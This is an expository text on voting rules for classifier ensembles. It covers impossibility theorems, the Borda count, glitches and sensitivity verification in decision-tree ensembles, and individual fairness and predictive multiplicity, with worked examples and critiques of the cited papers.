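The theorem proves that a troublesome table of scores exists but doesn't estimate how many there are, and such a guarantee can be very weak. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (2009) makes this point about Arrow's own result. With three candidates, each of the $n$ voters has six possible rankings, and Arrow's theorem guarantees only that, under a voting method without a dictator, at least one combination of these rankings gives a contradictory group ranking. The probability of a contradiction is therefore only guaranteed to be at least $6^{-n}$, which is about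 one in 60 million for ten voters.

Later theorems give much stronger bounds. According to *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018), if a reasonable method of pairwise comparison differs from every dictatorship in at least a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, the chance of a cycle among three candidates is at least a constant times $\varepsilon^3$. But this line of work assumes random voters. In *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (2009), each voter picks a ranking independently, with every ranking equally likely. Classifiers trained on the same data violate this assumption, since nearly all of them will rank "coat" first when given a clear photograph of a coat. The bounds also count cycles in pairwise votes, whereas soft voting produces no cycles and fails in another way.

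Under soft voting, the violations occur where "coat" and "dress" tie for the highest average. A tiny change in one score can then reverse the ensemble's choice without reversing any member's, as in the three-tree example. The only exceptions are ties where some member also scores the two equally.

When the members' scores change smoothly, a soft-voting ensemble therefore usually reverses its decision without any member reversing its own. How often such reversals occur in practice depends on how many inputs lie close to a tie, which can only be determined from data.

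Even an ensemble that meets the condition can change its decision after a tiny change in scores. An ensemble that copies one member satisfies model choice reversal, yet its decision changes abruptly wherever that member's two highest scores are equal. Kedziora describes the condition as a form of smoothness, in which small changes in scores cannot cause large changes in decisions. But a change counts as "small" here if no member reverses its order of two labels, however much its scores shift. A shift of 0.4 can therefore count as small when a shift of 0.0001 does not. The condition does provide an explanation for each change of decision, because some member always changed in the same way.

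### Should the strength of a preference count?

Two members score "coat" at 0.51 and "dress" at 0.49, and a third scores them at 0.02 and 0.98. Soft voting returns "dress", with averages of 0.347 for "coat" and 0.653 for "dress". If the third member's scores were instead 0.49 and 0.51, soft voting would return "coat". Model choice reversal rules out this difference, because every member ranks the labels in the same order in both cases. Yet it seems reasonable to give more weight to a member that is nearly certain than to one that scores the labels almost equally, and this is the purpose of averaging scores.

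Maskin raises the same objection to Arrow's independence condition, which he considers too strict because it prevents a voting method from responding to how strongly people prefer one candidate to another. He still does not want voters to state that strength as a number, because no known experiment can verify it and voters would have a reason to exaggerate.

These worries apply less to classifiers, because a model has no stake in the result and anyone can check its probabilities against outcomes. A model is called calibrated if it passes this kind of check. For example, among all the cases in which it gives its top label 0.8, that label should be correct about 80% of the time. A score of 0.8 therefore means the same thing for all calibrated models.

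The argument against comparing scores across classifiers is that many models' scores are not comparable. Pennock and colleagues point out that one classifier may report scores from 0 to 1 and another from −100 to 100, and that even on a shared scale, one may tend to give higher scores. Near a tie, a modest calibration error in one member is enough to change the label. Suppose two members favour "coat" by 0.10 each and a third favours "dress" by 0.25. The sum favours "dress" by 0.05. If the third member is overconfident and its margin should be half as large, the corrected sum favours "coat" by 0.075.

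One remedy is to rescale every member's scores so that its highest becomes 1 and its lowest 0. This makes the scales comparable but discards useful information, since scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 become 1, 0 and 0, as do scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. It also lets a third label affect the choice between two others, because that label may set the top or bottom of the scale.

A weaker condition fits soft voting better than model choice reversal does. With fixed positive weights, the ensemble can switch from "coat" to "dress" only if at least one member's score for "coat" falls relative to its score for "dress". Otherwise, the weighted sum of these score differences could not fall. That member may still rank the two labels in the same order.

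### Can real members produce the troublesome scores?

A violation matters only if some input leads to it. The second part of Kedziora's theorem guarantees that such an input exists if the function from inputs to scores is surjective, meaning that every combination of the members' possible scores occurs for at least one input.

This assumption is very strong for members trained on the same data, because it requires every combination of the members' rankings to occur. With ten members and three labels, there are about 60 million combinations of strict rankings. Even if each member can produce every ranking by itself, some combinations may never occur. Two identical members, for example, never disagree. Different members also constrain one another. If one tree separates applicants at an income of 30,000 and another at 20,000, no applicant can be above the first threshold and below the second,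 so the two trees never produce the corresponding scores together, although each can produce its own.

Surjectivity is sufficient for a violation but far from necessary, so an ensemble that doesn't satisfy this assumption can still be unsafe. The three-tree example needs only two inputs with nearly the same scores.

This also limits an argument Kedziora makes for weak learners, which are models too simple to represent complicated patterns. Kedziora presents the theorem as a further reason to build ensembles from simple models, because a model that cannot produce certain rankings may never reach the scores at which the conditions fail. For example, a tree with a single split has only two possible sets of scores, so it can rank three labels in at most two ways. But simplicity helps only if it removes the particular disagreements that cause the problem, and three single-split trees can still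 reproduce the whole three-tree example, since only tree 1 has to separate $x_1$ from $x_2$.

Some restrictions on members' scores do that. Take the ordered labels "low", "medium" and "high" risk, and suppose no member gives "medium" the lowest score. Any member that ranks "low" above "medium" must also rank it above "high". So if a majority prefers "low" to "medium", a majority prefers "low" to "high", and the same holds with "low" and "high" swapped. Pairwise majority therefore cannot produce a cycle. With an odd number of members, at least three, pairwise majority meets all four conditions.

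Economists call such rankings single-peaked. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tests how often they arise in a related problem, ranking language models by several measures such as accuracy and speed. It treats each measure as a voter and uses results on 57 school and university subjects. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject. But a search for cycles among sets of three measures found some in 51 of the 57 subjects. The study did not involve classifier ensembles, but it suggests checking which rankings the members produce before assuming either that every ranking can occur or that the troublesome ones cannot.

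### What unlimited data would change

Kedziora's second theorem gives conditions under which the conflict disappears. A model is fully consistent if the probability that it ranks any two labels differently from their true probabilities falls to zero as its training data grow without limit. This is stronger than the usual requirement, which concerns only the top label.

If all members are fully consistent, they end up ranking the labels the same way for a given input. Unanimity then settles every two-way choice, and the ensemble can reverse a choice only when all its members do. Soft voting violates model choice reversal with limited data but satisfies it in the limit. Accuracy of the ensemble as a whole isn't enough, because its members might still disagree. The members don't have to be right, since agreement on a wrong ranking would have the same effect.

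The theorem claims this for all inputs in almost all classification problems, where "almost all" is meant to exclude exact ties between the true probabilities of two labels. This is reasonable for a single input, because sets of probabilities with an exact tie take up no volume among all possible sets. But a classification problem has a separate set of probabilities for each input. In the gradual blend from a photograph of a coat to one of a dress, if the true probabilities change continuously, and "coat" is more probable at one end and "dress" at the other, the two must be equal somewhere in between. Changing the problem slightly would move the tie slightly but would not remove it.

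For continuous inputs, the result can therefore hold for almost all inputs but generally not for all of them. At the tie, chance can put the members' estimates on different sides however much data they have. Close to the tie, the members need very large amounts of data to agree. An estimate of a probability near one half from $n$ independent examples has a typical error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. If the true probability of "coat" is 0.51, it takes about 10,000 examples of that kind before the distance from one half is twice the typical error. If the true probability is 0.501, it takes about a million.

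Agreement also removes much of the reason for having an ensemble. If all members rank the labels the same way, the ensemble returns the label any one of them would have returned. The condition that no single model decides everything then holds only because the rule could respond to disagreements that no longer occur. Kedziora acknowledges that the same diversity that may reduce an ensemble's errors also creates these reversals.

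The paper's two pieces of advice also conflict. Weak learners are supposed to limit the range of rankings, but full consistency generally requires flexible models, because a model that is too simple usually cannot learn the true order of the labels at every input, however much data it receives.

### Would ranking points help?

Kedziora ends by conjecturing that the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, might meet the other three conditions, together with a slightly weaker form of model choice reversal, as the number of members becomes large. With three labels, each member gives 3 points to its top label, 2 to the next and 1 to the last, and the label with the most points wins.

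Maskin's modified independence condition is a natural option for the weaker form. It lets the choice between two candidates depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. If "shirt" lies between "coat" and "dress" in a member's ranking, the member probably prefers "coat" to "dress" more strongly than if the two were adjacent. The Borda count thus gets some information about strength of preference from rankings alone, so the members' scores need not be on the same scale.

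In this form, the conjecture holds for any number of members. The points lead of "coat" over "dress" is the total number of places by which the members rank "coat" above "dress", counting places below as negative. This lead can fall only if some member moves "dress" up relative to "coat". Unanimity holds too, because a label that every member ranks higher gets more points. Consistency holds if removing a label leaves the other labels' original points unchanged. Kedziora does not specify a weaker condition, so a stricter version may still be open.

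If the program recalculates the points for the remaining labels, consistency can fail. Gordienko and colleagues ranked language models by their average rank across measures, which works like a Borda count. Adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

The original form of model choice reversal still fails. In an example based on Maskin's percentages, nine of 20 members rank "coat" first, "shirt" second and "dress" third, and the other eleven rank "dress" first, "coat" second and "shirt" third. "Coat" wins with 49 points to 42 for "dress". If the nine members then swap "shirt" and "dress", "dress" rises to 51 points and wins, though no member has changed its order of "coat" and "dress". Each swap might need only a tiny change in scores.

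Maskin proves that, under some mild further conditions, the Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies modified independence. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) shows that, with more than three candidates and a finite electorate, the only rules that satisfy modified independence and treat voters and candidates equally are the Borda count, its exact reverse and a permanent tie. For exactly three candidates, *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs sensible rules that differ greatly from the Borda count. An ensemble that uses only rankings and has four or more labels has little room to improve on the Borda count without giving up one of these conditions.

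### Classifying several objects at once

A related group of theorems concerns ensembles that sort a whole batch of objects and must not leave any category empty. Object-by-object voting can break that requirement even if every member respects it:

| | Garment 1 | Garment 2 | Garment 3 | Garment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Coat | Dress | Coat | Shirt |
| Member 2 | Coat | Dress | Shirt | Coat |
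| Member 3 | Shirt | Dress | Coat | Coat |
| Majority | Coat | Dress | Coat | Coat |

Each member uses all three labels, but the majority vote labels nothing a shirt. François Maniquet and Philippe Mongin proved in 2016 that if a rule decides each object separately and adopts any label the members all agree on, it can rule out leaving a category empty only by always copying one member. This holds when there are at least three categories and at least as many objects as categories.

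*Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) proves that occasionally allowing an empty category does little to make better rules possible. Filmus assumes that the members choose their classifications independently from a distribution that treats all categories alike, and that no object gets nearly the same label every time. If the probability that the combined result uses every category is close enough to 1, the result almost always matches one member's classification, apart from a possible exchange of category names. The required probability does not depend on the number of members.

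Graded answers lead to a different result. *Continuous Classification Aggregation* (Meng, 2025) considers an infinite population of members, each of whom divides each of at least three objects among categories, say 60% coat and 40% dress. The combining rule must treat each object separately. If all members give a category the same total share across the objects, the combined result must give it that total too. If every member gives a category zero for some object, the result must also give it zero for that object. Only weighted averages meet these conditions. Federico Fioravanti had proved a similar result for finite groups.

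The contrast matches what Pennock and colleagues found for single inputs, where rankings alone lead to a dictator and comparable scores lead to an average. But if the output must be one label per object, taking the argmax brings the problem back. Three garments that each score 60% coat and 40% dress are all labeled coats, which leaves the category "dress" empty.

In November 2026, Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis avoided the problem in another way in *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships*, by letting the combined result give an object several categories. They name combining trained classifiers as one application. Their rules must treat each object separately and may assign only categories that some member proposed. For each assigned category, at least one member's classification must also be enough to secure it, whatever the others report. Under these conditions, each object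 and category has a fixed group of members, and the object gets the category whenever anyone in that group proposes it. If the rule must also treat all members equally, it has to assign every category that any member proposes.

These theorems apply only where every category must contain something, for instance when each category of public projects has its own budget. Most classifiers don't have this requirement, since a batch of loan applications may well contain none that should be refused.

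## Why do tree ensembles treat nearby inputs differently?

The reversals so far began with a small change in some member's scores. If the members are decision trees, even a tiny change in the input can change the scores a lot, because a tree's score jumps when the input crosses one of the tree's thresholds. *Decision Trees*, another chapter of scikit-learn's user guide, calls such predictions "piecewise constant".

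### Scores that move in steps

Adding or averaging trees keeps this step shape. Suppose a university scores applicants with two boosted trees, adds the two outputs and accepts anyone whose total is zero or more. Each tree has one threshold for the applicant's average grade:

| Grade | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8.62 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | Reject |
| Above 8.62, up to 8.68 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 | Accept |
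| Above 8.68 | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 | Reject |

The ensemble accepts an applicant with a grade of 8.65 but rejects applicants with 8.60 and 8.70. Its decision changes twice even though tree 1 favours acceptance and tree 2 favours rejection at every grade. Both changes violate Kedziora's condition.

If only the grade changes, the ensemble's score can change only at a grade threshold in one of the trees. Adding trees usually adds thresholds, but in a random forest it also makes each step smaller. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and one tree out of 100 changes its score, the average moves by at most 0.01. Boosted models have no such limit because they add the trees' outputs instead of averaging them.

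Ordinary neural networks have continuous scores, so the change in score shrinks towards zero as the change in input does. An average of continuous scores is also continuous, so two applicants with almost the same grade get almost the same score. The applicants can receive different decisions only if both scores are close to the cut-off.

With trees, a score far from the cut-off does not guarantee that nearby inputs get the same decision. In the table, the total jumps from −0.2 to 0.3 at a grade of 8.62. However, an applicant with a grade of 8.65 could gain or lose 0.02 without any change in score, whereas a continuous score would usually change slightly. The difference between trees and the network also matters less in practice if the network's score is continuous but very steep, because a small change in grade can then change that score a lot.

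### Glitches

Any admissions cut-off separates some applicants with nearly equal grades. The pattern in the table is harder to justify, because the decision changes back as the grade keeps rising. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call this a glitch. They illustrate it with the same three grades and a model that rejects applicants with 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

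Their definition uses three inputs, $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$, that differ in only one feature, with $x$ in the middle. The score at $x$ must be either lower than both of the others or higher than both. The magnitude of the glitch is the smaller of the two swings divided by the width of the range:

$$\frac{\min\{|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\ |f(x)-f(x^+)|\}}{|x^+-x^-|}.$$

For grades of 8.60, 8.65 and 8.70 in the table, the swings are 0.5 and 0.4 and the width is 0.10, so the magnitude is 0.4 / 0.10 = 4. Moving the outer grades in to 8.62 and just above 8.68 raises it to almost 6.7. The magnitude also depends on the feature's units, so dividing all grades by ten would make it ten times larger.

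If a score changes by at most $L$ times the change in input, no glitch can have a magnitude above $L/2$, because the distance from $x$ to its nearer neighbour is at most half the width. This limit doesn't apply to trees because they are step functions, which have no finite $L$. A score that only rises as a feature increases has no glitches in that feature, however steep it is.

Chandra and colleagues also trained a boosted-tree model to estimate from images of cells how likely a breast lump is to be malignant. One feature, "mean concave points", roughly counts the dents in the cells' outlines, and more deformed cells usually mean a higher risk of cancer. With every other feature fixed, the estimated probability was 80% at a value of 0.05069, 29% at 0.05259 and 71% at 0.0539. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

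The oncologists were judging the model's behaviour, and the example is weak evidence about patients. The standard error of the cell radius is −0.6 in all three inputs, but a standard error can't be negative, so no real patient could have these measurements.

### Does a glitch need two trees?

Chandra and colleagues state that every glitch involves two distinct trees, one with a threshold between $x^-$ and $x$ and another with a threshold between $x$ and $x^+$. A single tree that tests the grade twice, as follows, is a counterexample. It outputs −0.2 if the grade is at most 8.62, 0.3 if the grade is above 8.62 but at most 8.68, and −0.1 if the grade is above 8.68. These outputs match the totals in the two-tree table.

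The proof in the paper's appendix shows only that two thresholds must separate the three inputs. Without a threshold between $x^-$ and $x$, both inputs would reach the same leaf in every tree and get the same score, and the same holds for $x$ and $x^+$. The proof does not show that the two thresholds are in different trees.

The proposition becomes true if we also assume that no path from a tree's first question to a leaf tests the same feature more than once. Each tree then has at most one step as any one feature changes, so a swing in one direction and a swing back must come from different trees. Ordinary decision trees often test a feature repeatedly, so this assumption excludes many of them.

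The error doesn't affect the paper's later results on how hard glitches are to find, because those results use only the two thresholds. But it changes what glitches imply about ensembles. Combining trees can create a glitch that no individual tree has, as in the admissions table, but an ensemble can also inherit one from a single tree.

### What the searches found

Chandra and colleagues' search tool, Vikriti, translates the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. One variable for each threshold records which side the input is on, and one for each leaf records whether the input ends there. Constraints keep these variables consistent. For example, a grade below 8.62 must also be below 8.68, and an input must reach exactly one leaf in each tree.

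Vikriti makes three copies of the variables, one for each input in the glitch. It requires the copies to have the same values for all features but one, and the decision to change and then change back. A general-purpose solver either finds three such inputs or proves that there are none, unless it runs out of time.

Ten of the models came from *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a "robust" and an "unrobust" one for each of five datasets. Chandra and colleagues took 100 test cases for each feature in a model and searched a small neighbourhood around each case for glitches and robustness violations. A robustness violation occurs when some input in the neighbourhood gets a different label from the test case.

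They called a violation "anticipated" if the neighbourhood contained training examples with different labels, "unanticipated" if it contained at least two training examples and all had the same label, and inconclusive if it contained fewer than two. They separately searched all possible inputs, one feature at a time, for glitches with a magnitude above 0.001.

| Model | Violations: anticipated | Unanticipated | Inconclusive | Glitches near test cases | Features with a glitch anywhere |
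|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, robust | 190 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 8 |
| Breast cancer, unrobust | 104 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 8 |
| Diabetes, robust | 389 | 2 | 1 | 23 | 6 of 8 |
| Diabetes, unrobust | 349 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 8 of 8 |
| ijcnn1, robust | 35 | 137 | 86 | 34 | 12 of 22 |
| ijcnn1, unrobust | 133 | 217 | 46 | 31 | 12 of 22 |
| Web spam, robust | 0 | 333 | 128 | 0 | 68 of 76 |
| Web spam, unrobust | 10 | 96 | 19 | 72 | 98 of 99 |
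| Handwritten digits, robust | 784 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 254 of 369 |
| Handwritten digits, unrobust | 2,341 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 249 of 357 |

The models often had glitches somewhere in the input space, but rarely near actual cases. The search found none around the test cases for the robust web-spam model or either handwritten-digit model, although all three had glitches in most of their features. The robust ijcnn1 model, trained on a standard two-label benchmark, had only 34 glitches around 2,200 test cases. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce. The lack of glitches near the test cases for three models fits that explanation, but they haven't tested it.

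The same ijcnn1 model had 258 robustness violations. Of these, 35 were anticipated from the training data, 137 were unanticipated and 86 were inconclusive. Chandra and colleagues argue that counting violations overstates the number of anomalies, because some violations reflect a real boundary between labels. The argument is strong for the digit and diabetes models, where nearly all violations were anticipated, but weaker for ijcnn1, where only 14% were.

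The robust web-spam model had 333 unanticipated violations and no glitches near the same test cases, so looking only for glitches would have missed all the violations. A label that changes among identically labelled training examples and doesn't change back is not a glitch, but it may still be a mistake.

Five more models, for tasks such as predicting bankruptcy and heart failure, also had glitches. The largest magnitudes in the paper are less informative because several searches hit the 5,000-second limit. For a breast-cancer model with the same 22 features as the medical example, the largest reported magnitude is 0.1, yet the smaller swing in that example was 0.42. The researchers rescaled features to run from 0 to 1, so the width can't exceed 1 and the magnitude should be at least 0.42. Either the search stopped too early or the two figures use different scales.

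### Changing one feature and nothing else

Glitches involve small changes in one feature. An ensemble is sensitive to a chosen feature, or set of features, if the decision can change when only those features vary, by any amount. If the chosen feature is sex or race, a pair of inputs with different decisions is also evidence of individual unfairness.

*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-tree model that recommends television programmes from three numerical features. For one input, changing the third feature from 14 to 17 raises the total score from −1.1 to 0.7, which reverses an uncertain recommendation. For another, changing the first feature from 6 to 8 lowers the score from 10.1 to −9.9, which turns a nearly certain "yes" into a nearly certain "no".

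Their definition therefore requires a minimum level of confidence. Boosted-tree models usually convert the total score $s$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A model is sensitive at level $p$ if changing only the chosen features can move this probability from at least $0.5+p$ to at most $0.5-p$. With $p = 0.15$, which they use in their experiments, the probability must fall from at least 65% to at most 35%.

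### Why checking an ensemble is hard

Checking a single tree's robustness is easy because a program can go through its leaves one by one. Chen and colleagues give a method that takes time proportional to the tree's size. They note that the problem is NP-complete for ensembles. A program can quickly verify a proposed counterexample, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and such a method would also make it possible to solve every other problem in NP quickly.

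*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof that shows where the difficulty comes from, using only trees with a single split. Suppose we want to know whether some of the numbers 3, 7 and 12 add up to 15. Each number gets a tree that tests its own yes-or-no feature and outputs the number for "yes" and 0 for "no". One more tree tests the chosen feature and outputs −14.5 for "yes" and −15.5 for "no".

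If the first three trees add up to 15, the ensemble's score is 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the chosen feature. Any other total is a whole number at least 1 away from 15, so the score has the same sign whatever the chosen feature's value. The chosen feature can therefore change the decision only if some of the numbers add up to 15, as 3 and 12 do. Three numbers give eight combinations to try, but 100 give more than $10^{30}$. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target is NP-complete, so checking sensitivity is at least as hard.

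Ahmad and colleagues had already proved that sensitivity to one feature is NP-complete for trees with up to three questions on a path, but their proof didn't cover shallower trees. The problem becomes easy if the number of trees and their depth both have fixed limits. Varshney and colleagues add another easy case, in which each tree contains only one question and only a few features have to stay fixed.

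Chandra and colleagues prove that finding glitches is also NP-complete, even for trees with four questions on a path. They start from a logical formula with $m$ conditions and build two trees for each condition. One tree can output 1 only at low values of a control feature, the other only at high values, and both output 0 in between. At both low and high values, the score equals the number of conditions that the other features satisfy. The thresholds are just close enough that a glitch's magnitude exceeds $m$ only if all $m$ conditions hold, so finding such a glitch means solving the formula.

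Restricting how the trees are built can make robustness easier to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) keeps the thresholds that different trees use for the same feature far apart, so a small change in one feature can affect only one tree. Checking $m$ trees with $N$ nodes in total then takes time proportional to $N + m\log m$. According to *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), the same restriction isn't enough for boosted trees if the total change across features is limited. Boosted trees contribute different amounts to the score, so the checker must find which combination of trees to change within the limit, as in the problem of adding numbers to reach 15.

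NP-completeness concerns the worst case, but solvers often finish on real models. Varshney and colleagues checked ensembles of up to 800 trees with eight questions on a path. The time required depends heavily on the solver and the size of the ensemble. For the unrobust diabetes model, Chandra and colleagues' optimization solver took 0.8 seconds per feature on average, while a logic solver took 1,149 seconds. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), checking random forests with a tenth as many trees was 10 to more than 1,000 times faster.

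### Counting sensitive regions

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) introduces XCount, a tool that estimates how much of the input space is sensitive, which a single sensitive pair of inputs can't show. XCount divides the input space at every threshold in the ensemble, so the score is constant within each region. A feature with $k$ thresholds has $k+1$ intervals, and the number of regions is the product of these interval counts over all features.

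A region counts as sensitive if another region differs from it only in the chosen features, is at most $d$ thresholds away and has a score that differs by more than $G$. In Naik and colleagues' example, two trees split one feature at 3 and 4 and another at 2 and 3, which gives nine regions. If we choose the first feature and set $d=1$ and $G=80$, two of the nine regions are sensitive. They lie on either side of the first feature's threshold of 3 and have scores of 70 and −15.

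With $d=1$, the two regions share a boundary, so XCount finds places where arbitrarily close inputs get very different scores. But the definition doesn't require different decisions, so scores of 170 and 85 would also count, although both are positive.

An exact count needs too much memory for large ensembles. XCount instead takes each pair of nearby intervals of the chosen features and builds a compact diagram of how the ensemble's score differs between them. The same region can appear in several pairs, so XCount uses random sampling to estimate how many distinct regions there are in total. If the true count is $C$ and the estimate is $\hat{C}$, the guarantee is

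$$\Pr\left[(1-\varepsilon)C \le \hat{C} \le (1+\varepsilon)C\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Naik and colleagues set both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.1, so each estimate has at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. Of the estimates they could check against exact counts, 99% were within 10%.

The guarantee applies only when XCount finishes. Naik and colleagues tested it on 3,194 benchmark instances from ten datasets, with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, allowing 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per instance. It solved 1,552 instances, or 49%, while the best competing method solved 721. For ensembles with more than 400 thresholds, XCount solved fewer than half of the instances.

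They also used XCount to study L1 regularisation, a training penalty proportional to the absolute size of the trees' outputs. On Adult, a dataset of census records, they trained ensembles of 20, 30 and 40 trees at four strengths of the penalty and tested 13 features. They divided the input space the same way for all four strengths so that the counts were comparable. Stronger penalties generally reduced the number of sensitive regions, with almost no change in accuracy.

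This doesn't establish that regularisation made the decisions steadier. The penalty directly shrinks the trees' outputs, but the required score difference stayed at 0.5. If every output shrank by 20%, a difference of 0.6 would become 0.48 and no longer be counted, yet decisions based on whether the total is positive would stay the same. Counting only changes of label, or adjusting $G$ to the size of the scores, would separate steadier decisions from smaller scores.

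### Regions are not people

XCount counts every region equally, whether it contains half of all applicants or none. In the nine-region example, 22% of the regions are sensitive, but the share of real cases in them could be anything from 0% to 100%. Ten features with 20 thresholds each produce about 17 trillion regions, roughly 2,000 for every person alive, so nearly all must be empty.

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator might allow a credit-scoring model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. A model could pass that test even if most of its applicants were in sensitive regions, or fail it because of feature combinations that never occur. To estimate how many people are affected, a regulator would have to weight each region by its number of applicants.

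Varshney and colleagues address the same problem for individual pairs of inputs. For a model that recognizes handwritten digits, one search found two meaningless blobs that the model labelled 3 and 8. A search restricted to realistic inputs produced much better evidence of a weakness. It found a recognizable 3 that the model labelled 8 after a change to only 20 pixels.

One method favours inputs whose individual feature values are common in the training data. It treats the features as independent, so it can still accept an impossible combination of common values, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Another method excludes ranges of feature combinations that contain no training examples. It can rule out this combination, but only if its search for empty ranges finds one that includes it.

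## When is different treatment of similar inputs unfair or unreliable?

When a model makes decisions about people, a jump in its output can lead it to accept one applicant and refuse another who is nearly identical. The model's average accuracy does not justify this difference to the refused applicant. Their complaint can be stated precisely as a violation of individual fairness, the principle that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should receive similar treatment.

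### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this principle into a formula. Their classifier $M$ gives each person $x$ a probability for each outcome, and a program then draws the decision at random. A similarity metric $d(x,y)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how much two people differ for the task in question. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

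$$D(M(x),M(y)) \le d(x,y),$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. With two outcomes, $D$ is simply the difference between the two people's chances of the favourable one. This is a Lipschitz condition. If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 60% chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 55% and 65%.

A fixed cut-off gives everyone a chance of either 0 or 1. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least 30,000, and a 10,000 difference in income counts as a distance of 0.1. Applicants who earn 29,999 and 30,000 are 0.00001 apart, but their chances of approval differ by 1. If similarity varies continuously and applicants can have any income in between, every fixed rule that approves some and refuses others fails the condition in this way, for the same reason that every useful classifier jumps somewhere. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded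 Awareness* (2018) relaxes the condition by allowing a small extra difference $\tau$, but the cut-off still fails because the chances on either side of it differ by 1, the largest possible difference.

Whether the cut-off counts as fair depends entirely on the metric. If the lender sets the distance between everyone below 30,000 and everyone above it to 1, the cut-off is fair by definition. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the metric is among the most challenging parts of their framework. They want the metric to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out that people who count as similar in one context may not in another. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions that a human arbiter could supply the metric instead, though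 people could then dispute the choice of arbiter.

Some distances are easier to agree on. Naik and colleagues count sensitivity to race as unfairness, which in effect sets the distance between people who differ only in race to 0.

### Fair members can make an unfair ensemble

If each member of an ensemble meets the condition, the average of their probabilities does too, because averaging doesn't magnify differences. But soft voting takes the argmax of that average instead of drawing a decision at random from it, so 0.501 becomes approval and 0.499 becomes refusal. Dwork and colleagues prove that fairness survives any further processing of an outcome once the program has drawn it. This guarantee doesn't cover the argmax, which works on the probabilities themselves.

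Hard voting can enlarge differences even when the members vote at random. If three members each approve an applicant independently with probability $p$, the majority approves with probability $3p^2-2p^3$. For two applicants with $p=0.45$ and $p=0.55$, the majority's approval probabilities are about 0.425 and 0.575, so a permitted difference of 0.10 becomes 0.15. With 101 members, the probabilities are about 0.16 and 0.84. As the number of members grows, the vote approaches a fixed cut-off.

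Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved similar results for other combinations, including a student's chance of getting into at least one college. If one student has a 10% chance at every college and another has 20%, applying to five colleges gives them chances of 41% and 67%, so a gap of 10 percentage points becomes 26. With enough colleges, both chances approach 100% and the gap closes, but few students apply to that many. Dwork and Ilvento also found that adding a fair college to a fair system keeps the system fair if every student already has at least an even chance of admission somewhere and has at least an even chance at the new college.

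Another of their results concerns tasks that compete for the same person. Suppose two people are equally suited to a job, and the job advertiser bids to reach each of them half the time. A household-goods advertiser outbids it 80% of the time for the first person and 20% for the second. The job advertisement then reaches the first person 10% of the time and the second 40%, although the job advertiser treated them identically. For any two tasks with non-trivial metrics, there are classifiers that are fair separately but unfair when the tasks compete, whatever rule decides which task wins.

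Checking members one by one can therefore miss unfairness in the whole ensemble. *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* (2022) reports that trained ensembles, too, can be unfair in ways that their members' fairness scores don't reveal. Such checks can also raise false alarms. In an example from *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017), the members favour one sex or the other, but an ensemble that picks a member at random accepts 22% of men and 22% of women. The equal rates make the ensemble fair between groups, but they guarantee less to any one applicant.

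### Justified, accidental and model-dependent boundaries

Under a continuous metric, every useful rule with fixed decisions violates individual fairness somewhere, so a violation alone doesn't show that anyone was wronged. It helps to ask why the boundary is where it is.

A justified cut-off has a reason that someone can state without mentioning the model. A lender might refuse loans whose repayments would exceed 40% of income, because defaults become much more common around that level. The exact figure is partly a convention, and 39% would have worked just as well. But applicants can know the rule in advance, and a higher income never counts against them.

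An accidental boundary has no such reason behind it. The university's two-tree model accepted a grade of 8.65 and rejected 8.70 only because of where the two trees' thresholds happened to fall, so an admissions officer could not use the grade to justify the rejection.

A decision can also depend on the choice of model. An equally accurate model could place the same applicant on the other side of the boundary, even when the deployed model's boundary looks sensible, with higher incomes on the favorable side. Finding such cases requires training other models and comparing their decisions, because inspecting the deployed model can't reveal them.

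### How many people does the choice of model affect?

The models that would have done about as well form the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. If $L(h)$ is the error rate of model $h$ and $h^*$ is the best model of a given type, the set contains every model of that type with

$$L(h) \le L(h^*) + \varepsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. Predictive multiplicity is disagreement among these models about individual cases. Equal accuracy leaves plenty of room for it. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of people can disagree about 20% of them, if their errors fall on different people.

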